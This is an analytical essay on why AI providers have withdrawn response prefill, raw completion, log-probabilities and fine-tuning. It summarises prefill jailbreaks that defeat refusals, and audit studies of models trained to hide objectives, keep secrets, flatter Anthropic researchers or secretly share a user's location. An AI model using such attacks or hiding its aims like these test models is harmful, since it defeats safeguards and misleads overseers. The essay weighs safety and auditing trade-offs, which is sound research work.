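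Vetting customers limits who can upload data, and OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning goes further by closing the service to many customers. Experiments on models can't measure how well vetting works, because that depends on who applies and what the provider can find out about them. Vetting should discourage someone who wants a cheap, anonymous attack. It would do little to prevent the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, because a company tuning a homework tutor would pass the checks.

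## Which developers have closed or kept these interfaces, and why?

Developers have withdrawn several of these interfaces, including OpenAI's fine-tuning service. By November 2026, Anthropic's newer models did not accept response prefill, and OpenAI's last completion models had reached their scheduled shutdown date. Other providers, including companies that host open-weight models, still offered some of these interfaces.

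The table describes each provider's own hosted service as of November 2026, unless another date is given. "Not found" means the provider's guides to its current models don't mention the interface. "Not checked" means the entry has not yet been confirmed or ruled out using the provider's own documentation. "Second-hand" means the information comes from someone other than the provider.

| Provider | Response prefill | Raw completion | Custom template | Log-probabilities | Fine-tuning |
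|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Error from Claude 4.6 on; works on older models | Legacy; dropped from the Python library on 20 August 2026 | Not found | Not found | Through Amazon Bedrock (second-hand, May 2026) |
| OpenAI | No (second-hand) | Last models due to end in September and October 2026 | Not found | Varies among GPT-5 models (second-hand); GPT-6 not checked | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
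| Google | Researchers used it in 2026; documentation not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Through Vertex AI (second-hand, May 2026) |
| xAI | Not checked | Legacy; not for reasoning models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral | Yes (second-hand) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek | Yes (second-hand) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
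| Moonshot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Alibaba | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Varies | Some offer it | On vLLM servers, if the operator allows it | Varies; 23% of endpoints on OpenRouter in 2025 | Not checked |
| Thinking Machines' Tinker | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |

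The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are much better supported than the rest. The gaps for Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba concern only their hosted services, and all four have published model weights that users can run themselves.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefill

Anthropic once promoted prefill as a distinctive feature, but its current guide explains how to stop using it. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, the Claude 4.6 models and later models return an error when a request ends with a partial assistant message. Models before 4.6 still accept a prefill. Callers can still write complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation (full-turn prefill) on both new and old models.

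Because the request fails, a program that relied on an opening brace stops working when its owner switches to a newer model. This is disruptive but easy to notice. If the API had instead treated the brace as a finished turn, the model would have started a fresh reply, and the program might have received text that it couldn't parse.

Few customers can keep prefill for long by staying on an older model. Of the sixteen current models Anthropic names, only Claude Haiku 4.5 predates the cut-off. Anthropic retired another older model, Claude Opus 4.1, on 5 August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, though outside researchers could apply for continued access through a research programme. As Anthropic retires the remaining older models, ordinary customers will lose prefill without any further change to the interface.

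Anthropic's stated reason is that its models have become more capable and better at following instructions, so most uses no longer require prefill. Its guide lists substitutes for common uses, such as fixing an output format or resuming an interrupted answer. For refusals, Anthropic claims that Claude now judges better when to refuse, and that a clear request should be enough.

This explains why many customers may not miss prefill, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed it for those who would, since a model that follows instructions well can still continue supplied text. The guide doesn't mention attacks, competitors or the cost of supporting the feature.

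Anthropic has also been retiring its older text-completion interface. Version 1.0 of its Python library, released on 20 August 2026, removed the interface, which had long been deprecated according to the release notes. It also removed three sampling settings from the library's chat methods: temperature and two limits on which tokens the model can draw. A caller can still use a feature removed from the library by writing the request by hand, for as long as the server accepts it.

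### What callers can't control on Claude Opus 5.5

More recent Claude models also restrict the reasoning before an answer, the form in which the answer begins, and the conversation history. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes these limits. Claude Fable 5.1 already had them at its release on 1 September 2026.

Claude Opus 5 let callers turn off thinking except at its highest effort settings. Opus 5.5 returns an error if they try, and they can only adjust how much effort the model puts in. The model may still answer an easy question without thinking first, but the caller no longer decides when it does. By default, the API also omits the text from the reasoning blocks it returns.

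The change matters for prefill because Struppek and colleagues' general prefixes worked best on gpt-oss when the caller left the reasoning empty and wrote the start of the answer. A caller can do neither on Opus 5.5. However, nobody has shown that Opus 5.5 would be vulnerable to the same attack if Anthropic allowed both.

Forcing Opus 5.5 to use a tool also returns an error. A tool is a function that the calling program offers the model, such as a database search. Earlier models let the caller require a call to any tool or to a particular one. With Opus 5.5, the caller can permit or forbid tool calls and require their contents to match a schema, but the model decides whether to make one. A forced tool call is partly like a prefill because the caller determines how the reply begins, so a model that must call the database search can't open with a question or a refusal.

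The remaining limit concerns editing. The conversation that a program sends with each request normally includes blocks that hold the model's earlier reasoning. With Opus 5.5, the API checks whether anything before each of those blocks has changed. Suppose a conversation contains these parts:

1. The system prompt
2. A question about rain
3. The model's reasoning and answer
4. A question about snow
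5. The model's reasoning and answer

If the caller rewrites the answer about rain and sends everything back with a new question, the reasoning about snow no longer matches its history. On accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, the request fails unless the caller has asked the API to drop the affected reasoning. On older accounts, it fails only if the caller has chosen that behaviour. The caller can avoid the problem by adding new instructions at the end instead of editing earlier ones.

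As Anthropic describes the check, a caller can still use full-turn prefill by starting a new conversation with invented assistant turns, which contain no reasoning blocks to check. But a caller who inserts an invented turn into the middle of a real conversation can't keep the genuine reasoning that came after it.

Reasoning blocks also work only with certain models. Opus 5.5 can read blocks from Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, but not from Fable or Mythos models. If a request includes a block that the model can't read, the API removes the block and the request still succeeds.

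Anthropic gives no reason for these limits in its description of Opus 5.5. In its prompting guide, it reports that letting Claude decide how much to think worked better in internal evaluations than the older mode, in which the caller set a thinking budget. This result supports letting Claude manage its own reasoning, but it doesn't explain why a caller can't turn reasoning off or require a tool call.

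### The end of OpenAI's completion models

OpenAI introduced its completion endpoint in June 2020 and its chat interface in March 2023. In July 2023, it labelled the completion endpoint "legacy" and reported that chat accounted for 97% of GPT use through its API. It kept the endpoint open but had no plans to release new models publicly through it. OpenAI gave three reasons for the change: structured prompts often produced better results, chat lowered the risk of prompt injection, and retiring older models would help it make better use of its computing capacity.

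According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down eleven completion models on 4 January 2024, five of them base models and six tuned to follow instructions. It replaced them with three newer models: the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for the two base models in October 2024. In September 2025 it announced that it would shut down all three on 28 September 2026, citing declining use, better reliability and an easier choice of models for developers.

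The shutdown appears to have happened on time. The community-maintained site endoflife.date, which records when software support ends, lists babbage-002 and davinci-002 as having ended on 28 September but has no separate entry for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. By 18 November, OpenAI had removed all three from its list of upcoming shutdowns. This is good evidence, although a list can repeat a planned date without anyone having tested the endpoint.

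The three models may not have been the last. OpenAI's schedule also listed names such as `gpt-4-completions` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-completions`, with a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. These were probably versions of its chat models for the completion endpoint, though OpenAI didn't explain the names in the schedule. If so, access to base models ended in September, and completion access to the old chat models ended about four weeks later.

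OpenAI recommended chat models as replacements for all three. In its guide to the old endpoint, OpenAI treated the choice between the two interfaces mainly as a choice of models, and showed how to turn a completion prompt into a single user message. That conversion suits an instruction to translate a sentence, but it changes the task when the prompt is an unfinished game record, because the model then receives the record as a message to answer instead of text to continue.

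OpenAI's chat interface doesn't seem to offer prefill as an alternative. In the forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a developer wanted to stop a reply, insert a few characters and let the model carry on. Another contributor replied that OpenAI always opens a new assistant turn after the supplied text. In the notation used earlier, where s is the caller's text, the model would receive

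b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

A true response prefill would stop after s. Here the model starts another reply, so it may continue the text, repeat it or do something else. The contributor recalled that the original GPT-4 usually continued it. This account comes from a forum answer, not an official specification. If it is correct, Jiang and colleagues' prefill result for GPT-3.5 may come from a weaker form of the technique than the one Claude accepted.

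Access to log-probabilities has also narrowed since OpenAI's 2024 changes to how callers could combine them with logit bias. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, quotes an error message stating, without explanation, that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Contributors could still get some from GPT-5.1 with certain request settings. OpenAI lets callers turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra but lists no such setting for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a rule tied to reasoning could affect the two models differently.

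### How OpenAI is closing fine-tuning

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that the service would close. The table lists the steps in that closure and the retirement dates of the models customers had already tuned.

| Date | Change |
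|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 end |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can't start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions end, along with all tuned versions |

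OpenAI promised that tuned models would remain available until it retired the underlying models. At the time, that could have meant years of further use. But OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October 2026, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 just before the deadline will be able to use the tuned model for only about a week.

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require retiring it sooner. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its retirement schedule doesn't state whether it was relying on that exception.

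In an email to developers quoted in Sawers (2026), *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. OpenAI said it was therefore seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. In 2025, it was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses as the tailored alternative to an off-the-shelf model. Anthropic gave a very similar explanation for withdrawing prefill.

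The claim about demand is plausible, but OpenAI's own decisions probably affected demand too. According to a customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, by then customers could train only GPT-4.1 models on example replies and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. Fewer people may have wanted fine-tuning because OpenAI didn't offer it on its best models, which left them comparing a tuned GPT-4.1 with an ordinary GPT-5.5 from a later generation.

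Sawers quotes engineers who see a wider change. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, argues that fine-tuning works but costs too much, takes too long and is too risky for both providers and customers. Laurie Voss, who works at a company that monitors AI systems, thinks a few specialist companies are training models more than ever, while most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells products for that second approach and so has a commercial interest in this account. The article's quotations from OpenAI's email don't depend on the engineers' views.

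### Where the interfaces remain

Providers of open-weight models have less to gain from closing an interface, because users can move to another host or run the model themselves. Their hosted services still differ in the interfaces they offer. Decart's *Create completion* documents a raw completion endpoint, using Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the example model. It describes the endpoint as a legacy option for older programs and benchmark software, and recommends chat for new applications.

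Nebius offers raw completion for text models but no prefill in chat, the opposite of older Claude models. In *Ability to continue last message in /chat/completions / prefill response*, a customer asked for prefill so that the model could resume interrupted replies about an image. The completion endpoint couldn't do this because Nebius offered its vision models only through chat. Nebius had marked the request as under review.

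People who run models on their own computers have more choice. LM Studio's *Completions (Legacy)* states that OpenAI no longer supports the endpoint but LM Studio, a program for running models locally, will continue to. The page recommends base models and warns that chat models may produce unexpected tokens.

LiteLLM is software that connects programs to many providers. Its guide *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting prefill. The Anthropic entry is now true only of older models, so the other two may need qualifications as well. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* provides independent evidence that some route to prefill existed for one DeepSeek model and one Google model, because its experiments used prefill on both. It doesn't show that either company promises to keep prefill available.

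xAI still documents a completion endpoint, but xAI's *Legacy & Deprecated* excludes reasoning models from it. The endpoint can return the prompt along with the output, while logit bias appears in the documentation as unsupported.

Callers who have lost access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service can still find hosted fine-tuning elsewhere, though not for OpenAI's closed models. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered it for Gemini through its cloud platform, Vertex AI, and that customers could tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Liu and colleagues used both Google's service and Tinker in their experiments on books, which supports the table's entries for those two services.

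### Motives the providers don't state

Reasoning models partly explain why developers have closed or limited these interfaces. Prefill, raw completion and log-probabilities were simplest when a model's first token was also the first token of its answer. When a model reasons before answering, the provider has to decide where the caller's text belongs. Anthropic already disallowed prefill with extended thinking, and xAI and OpenAI have each limited an older interface for reasoning models.

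But reasoning doesn't make prefill impossible, as Struppek and colleagues' attacks on reasoning models showed. It also doesn't fully explain Anthropic's decision, because Opus 5 rejects prefill even though callers can turn its thinking off, which would leave an obvious place for their text. Anthropic may have wanted one rule for all its new models.

Stopping rivals from copying models is a more plausible motive for restricting access to reasoning than for withdrawing prefill, because written reasoning is useful training data for competitors. Anthropic omits reasoning from replies by default, and Opus 5.5 may decline requests to reproduce it in the answer. Tying reasoning to its original conversation could also help keep it hidden, by making it harder to replay under new instructions designed to reveal it.

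Saving money could also explain the editing rule. Providers can save the results of processing the start of a conversation and reuse them as long as that text stays the same. At Opus 5.5's prices, processing 100,000 tokens of history costs $0.40, while reading them from the cache costs $0.02. Discouraging edits would lower customers' bills and presumably Anthropic's computing costs. Reasoning written for one set of instructions may also mislead the model when it appears under another. Anthropic could have adopted the rule for any of these reasons.

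Cost has more direct support as a reason for OpenAI, which cited computing capacity when it retired its first completion models. Every old interface also needs testing and documentation, even if few people use it. An April 2026 email quoted in *Deprecation notice* says that retiring older models would improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Customers made similar guesses about fine-tuning. One in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another in the longer thread blamed a shortage of computing power, but neither claimed inside knowledge.

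Preventing misuse would also be a natural motive, since both prefill and fine-tuning can defeat refusals, but neither company acted as if the risk were urgent. Anthropic left prefill available on its older models, and OpenAI gave active fine-tuning customers eight months. OpenAI had also published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, which let anyone prefill or fine-tune those models.

A gradual closure could still have a safety purpose. More capable models could do more harm if misused, so a company might accept prefill on an old model and reject it on a new one. OpenAI first shut out organisations with no record of fine-tuning, which would exclude most people looking for a cheap, anonymous attack. A company might also wind down any product this way to avoid disrupting its existing customers.

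Anthropic took the closure of partial-turn prefill into account when it left the technique out of Claude Opus 4.6's misuse score. This shows that Anthropic recognised a safety benefit, but it may have closed the interface for other reasons.

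## What does closing an interface cost, and does it make misuse harder?

When a provider closes an interface, everyone loses access to it, whatever they used it for. For example, software developers, auditors and people seeking harmful answers had all found uses for prefill.

### What developers can use instead

Anthropic names five uses of prefill and suggests a substitute for each. Only the substitute for fixing a format comes with a guarantee.

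| Use of prefill | Substitute | What the caller can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a format or choosing a label | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of labels | Structured outputs guarantee the format, with some exceptions |
| Skipping the introduction | An instruction to start directly | No guarantee; Anthropic suggests deleting any introduction that still appears |
| Avoiding a needless refusal | A clearer request | No guarantee, though prefill gave none either |
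| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks for the rest | No guarantee that the text will join up |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn or through a tool | The reminder reaches the model, but not as its own words |

As Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains, the feature works by constrained decoding. The caller supplies a schema, and the software lets the model sample only tokens that fit it. If A is the set of allowed tokens at one position, the new probability of a token v in A is

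p′(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u in A} p(u)

and every other token gets zero. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6, "complaint" 0.3 and "praise" 0.1, and the schema allows only the two labels. Their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the reply can't start with "Sure". Unlike an opening brace, the schema applies at every position, so for JSON the substitute is stronger than prefill.

The guarantee has exceptions. A refusal overrides the schema, so a program may receive a refusal message instead of the record it expected. A reply that reaches the token limit may stop before the closing brace, and a label may come back with different capitalization. The schema can't limit the size of a number or the length of a string, although some of Anthropic's libraries check those limits after the reply arrives. Required fields come before optional ones, regardless of the order the caller chose.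 The first request with a new schema also takes longer.

The refusal exception matters for safety as well as convenience. A schema fixes part of a reply's text, and if it could also prevent a refusal, a caller might use it much like a prefill.

For a complaint classifier, structured outputs are more reliable than having the model choose a label with a tool, because they don't depend on the model deciding to call one. Callers can't force a tool call on Claude Opus 5.5, so the model may answer in prose without choosing a label. Anthropic recommends stating in the prompt when the tool applies, but the model may not follow that instruction.

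The substitute for resuming an interrupted reply is to send the model a new request that quotes the end of the text so far. The model then starts a new reply rather than continuing the old one, so it may repeat a few words, rephrase the unfinished sentence or add an introduction. A person reading a chat would hardly mind, but software assembling a long table has to join the two parts and check the result. Anthropic also suggests retrying the whole request, which means paying for the same text twice.

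Some developers had prefills in many parts of their code. ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complains that Anthropic gave no deprecation period and offers a wrapper that turns each prefill into an instruction in the system prompt. Programs then run again, but the model has to write the opening that the program used to supply.

The loss of prefill does not always produce an obvious error. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the release notes of a framework for building AI agents, mentions silent failures and malformed requests when a conversation ended with an assistant message. Agno's fix adds a user message after the caller's text, so that text becomes a full-turn prefill. This works for an agent whose history happened to end with an assistant message, but not for a program that relied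 on prefilling an opening brace.

Anthropic's list doesn't cover callers who want the model to continue text they wrote. A poet who used to supply "Grey morning, and" can ask for a poem that starts with those words, and will probably get one. But the model is then following a request as an assistant, which may matter to a novelist and certainly matters to a researcher who studies continuation behaviour.

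### What auditors lose

An auditor is a person or program that looks for knowledge, aims or habits that a model doesn't reveal when asked. Customers lost prefill on Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's auditing agent could use it and could also make the model write in roles other than the assistant's. Anthropic credits prefill with "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself, but gives no figures. It also told the agent to use less partial-turn prefill and more full-turn prefill on every model it audits.

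Anthropic has published an adapted version of this audit as a toolkit called Petri. A researcher who runs Petri on Opus 4.6 through the public interface can't use partial-turn prefill, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the audit.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective that it was supposed to conceal, then compared ways of discovering it, including prefill and sampling the user's turn. According to Li and colleagues, prefill recovered partial hints about the objective. In user-turn sampling, the model writes what the user would say. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that secrecy training mainly affects what a model writes as the assistant, so the model may be more likely to reveal the secret when it writes as the user. User-turn sampling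 requires an interface that can leave a user's turn unfinished, which few hosted chat services offer.

Cywiński and colleagues tested both techniques on models with planted secrets. One model hinted at a secret word but never wrote it. Another followed a coded instruction in its prompt without disclosing it, and a third had learned the user's gender in training but denied knowing it. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from each technique's output.

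With either technique, the smaller model identified the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. These rates look somewhat better than they are, because guessing would get the gender right half the time and the model had five attempts at the instruction. The secret word was harder because training had strongly suppressed it in English, though asking for it in another language helped. Methods that read the models' internal activity also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might have revealed the secrets anyway, so their results don't show that auditors needed prefill.

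### Hidden behaviours and censored knowledge

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools directly in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of a Llama 3.3 model by planting 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in four ways, and trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The two best tools, one sampling the user's turn and the other sampling plain text without any chat format, raised this to more than 50%. In both, a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results, so some of the gain may have come from the second model's work rather than from the interface. When agents had to operate such tools themselves, they often used them only five to ten times before going back to ordinary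 chat.

One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other users normally, so an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing unusual. When the agent had the model write user messages, some introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent those messages back, and the model responded with flattery. Training had taught the model how to answer its users and also what they were like, and *Magpie* extracts this second kind of knowledge.

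These tools worked best on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from invented documents, and the gains were smaller for some models that had learned it from example conversations. How the behaviour was planted therefore affects how useful an interface appears, so it is hard to predict how well these tools would find behaviour that arose by accident.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese open-weight models rather than models with planted secrets. Developers had trained these models to censor subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had evidently learned facts that they usually withheld or contradicted. The researchers selected 90 questions on which Qwen3-32B often gave false answers and checked the replies against more than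 1,500 facts.

Sampling without the chat template, showing the model earlier examples, and fine-tuning it on honest answers worked best. Prefilling the assistant's reply also produced more correct facts and fewer refusals, but it increased false statements in the smaller of the two main test models. Without a template, the larger model continued a document that contrasted a censored AI with an unbiased one. It still wrote some falsehoods, but usually as examples of what the censored AI would say.

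Sampling the user's turn produced less honest answers than ordinary chat. The smaller model tended to stop before revealing anything. The larger one often finished the user's message and then answered it as the assistant, with the censorship intact. The technique was among the best on AuditBench but backfired here, and an auditor may not know in advance which kind of model they are testing.

Sampling without a template and showing earlier examples also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. No technique eliminated false answers. Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller Qwen3 model, where ten replies to each question revealed 73% of the facts, compared with 26% before. The training examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model.

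### Getting a model to disclose its instructions

In *Spilling the Beans*, the models' secrets were in their system prompts. In one task, for example, the model had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. Full-turn prefill, which recovered nothing from GPT-4.1, was the weaker form of prefilling. Li and colleagues tested the stronger form, response prefill, separately on Claude Sonnet 4.

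Claude disclosed up to 40% of the details when asked directly, up to 71% after a full-turn prefill, and all of them on every task with a response prefill. Claude disclosed more than GPT-4.1 to begin with, so the result may not apply to other models.

Response prefills also drew out less of the truth when the system prompt gave Claude a harmless false objective to confess to. The share of true details it disclosed fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks. It mentioned the false objective in at least 97% of the interrogations, so an objective that a model names after a prefill may not be its real one. The false objective had less effect on GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to admit its mistakes, leaving the results unchanged on three of the four tasks. But that fine-tuning also reduced how often the model followed its system prompt when a user contradicted the prompt, from 72% to 61%.

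Log-probabilities can also help an auditor. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that amplifies the differences between a tuned model's scores and those of a reference model. If a word has a probability of 0.001 in one model and 0.00001 in the other, neither is likely to write it, but the hundredfold difference may point to something the tuning added. The method needs scores from both models, and the text of their replies isn't enough.

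The table compares the techniques across four of these studies. "Not reported" means the study gave no separate result for the technique.

| Technique | Interface it needs | Planted secrets (Cywiński and colleagues) | Planted behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Censored models (Casademunt and colleagues) | Secret instructions (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant's reply | Response prefill | Over 90% in two of three settings | Not among the two best tools | Helped | All details from Claude Sonnet 4, fewer with a false objective |
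| Sampling the user's turn | Control of the template | Over 90% in two of three settings | Over 50%, against 37% for chat | Did harm | Not reported |
| Sampling plain text | Raw completion | Not reported | Over 50%, against 37% for chat | Among the best | Not reported |
| Adding earlier turns | Ordinary chat | Little effect | Not reported | Among the best | Up to 71% from Claude Sonnet 4, none from GPT-4.1 |
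| Fine-tuning for honesty | Fine-tuning API or weights | Not reported | Not reported | Among the best | 28% to 100% from GPT-4.1 |

An auditor who has only ordinary chat can still supply earlier turns and ask a model to judge its own answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own replies as if another model had written them, they identified the false ones almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. Outside auditing can therefore continue without prefill. But no technique worked in every case, so closing an interface leaves auditors with fewer options when other techniques fail.

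### Does closing prefill make misuse harder?

Jiang and colleagues' prefill attack on Claude 3 Opus succeeded on about half of their harmful requests. That attack is no longer available on Anthropic's strongest models, so an attacker has to find another attack or use another model.

Other attacks exist, but some take more work. In Ahmed and colleagues' book experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed to continue a book only after 258 altered requests. An account that sends hundreds of versions of one harmful request also gives the provider more chances to notice it than one that succeeds the first time. This is a good reason to block an easy, reliable attack even when others remain.

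The main argument against closure is that attackers can switch to open-weight models. Struppek and colleagues point out that these models support prefill by design and anyone who runs one can turn off the filters around it. They also note that open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. If an open-weight model gives an equally useful answer, disabling prefill on a closed model mostly changes which model the attacker uses.

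What matters is the marginal risk, meaning the additional harm that an open interface makes possible when people could use something else. Suppose each route to a harmful answer has a value a × q, where a is the chance of getting an answer and q is its usefulness from 0 to 1. The attacker picks the route with the highest value. The benefit of closing prefill is then

max(with prefill, other attacks, open model) − max(other attacks, open model)

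The numbers in the table are invented:

| Situation | Closed model with prefill | Closed model, other attacks | Open-weight model | Benefit of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 | 0 |
| Specialised task | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Specialised task, strong rival attack | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.21 |
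| Specialised task, better open model | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.06 |

Most of the requests in Struppek and colleagues' tests asked for general information that needed little reasoning, as in the first row. Open-weight models answered them readily after a prefill, so closing prefill on Claude probably does little to keep that information from anyone. The case for closure depends on specialised tasks that the strongest closed models do much better than open-weight models do. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve, so the benefit of closure may be temporary.

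The advantage also varies by task. An open-weight model could be worse than a closed one at finding software vulnerabilities but equally good at answering chemistry questions, and an average over many benchmarks would hide this. Struppek and colleagues compared open-weight models with one another, not with closed ones, so their results can't show how much closure helps on the most dangerous tasks.

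Measuring this directly would be more convincing than the calculation. Testers with a fixed budget could attack the same model with and without prefill, using any other methods they liked, and compare the most harmful answers they got. Anthropic's misuse score for Opus 4.6 can't replace this test because it leaves out partial-turn prefill.

Removing log-probabilities is roughly comparable to removing prefill, and Carlini and colleagues' attack needed about 15 times as many queries without them. But that attack extracted parameters, so the figure doesn't measure how much effort it takes to get a harmful answer once prefill is gone.

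### Options between open and closed

A provider could keep prefill and check the output with a separate classifier, which doesn't depend on the model refusing. Anthropic runs classifiers for cybersecurity and biology on Opus 5.5, and when they block a request, the caller can have another model answer it. If a prefill works 90% of the time and the classifier independently catches 95% of the harmful replies, 4.5% of attempts succeed. If the attacker's best alternative to prefill works 10% of the time, closing prefill as well lowers the success rate to 0.5%.

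The two measures therefore work better together, which may be why a cautious provider would want both. But classifiers that cover biology and cybersecurity wouldn't catch a prefilled reply that helps someone harass a neighbour. A provider that relied on classifiers would also have to test them on replies that start mid-sentence, since the words that reveal the subject may be in the caller's opening. Every classifier also blocks some harmless replies, so customers would still be inconvenienced, though in a different way.

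Another option is to restore only the safer uses of prefill. A provider could sign the text its model produces and accept a partial reply only if the signature matches. Customers could then resume an interrupted answer, but nobody could supply an opening the model hadn't produced. An attacker could still collect replies until one started to comply, then resume it several times. This would add little to what repeated ordinary calls already allow, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The provider could also accept a short list of approved openings, such as a single brace. Neither option would help most auditors, who need to write their own openings.

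With vetted access, a provider could give approved researchers prefill, sampling in other roles and log-probabilities on its newest models without opening these features to the public. Researchers would have to identify themselves, the provider could record what they did, and those who misused their access could lose it. This approach seems to fit the evidence best, since the auditing studies show benefits from interfaces that most customers don't need. But approval takes time and favours people backed by institutions. The provider also decides who may look for faults in its product, which is awkward when the findings could embarrass it.

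Anthropic in effect already has separate access tiers, because it kept prefill on older models and removed it from newer ones. This limits misuse of the most capable models, but auditors have their strongest tools only on the older models, which matter least. Selling access would be worse for both limiting misuse and auditing, since it would exclude students but not wealthy attackers.

Regulators could reduce the provider's control over who gets access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a natural place to set terms for outside evaluators, and the auditing studies suggest that those terms should name particular interfaces. Cywiński and colleagues observe that before a model's release, outside auditors generally have only "black-box" access, meaning they can send text and read the output. Cywiński and colleagues count sampling from an unfinished user turn as black-box access,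 but a provider might use the term for ordinary chat alone. An evaluator promised black-box access may therefore be unable to use several of the most effective techniques.

Once a model's weights are published, outsiders no longer need the developer's permission to study it, but other barriers remain. Casademunt and colleagues tried only black-box techniques on the largest censored models because those models were too big for them to fine-tune or examine internally. For closed models, permission still matters most. Li and colleagues ran their prefill experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's standard interface, without special access. Of the models Anthropic now lists as current, an outsider could repeat the experiment only on Claude Haiku 4.5.
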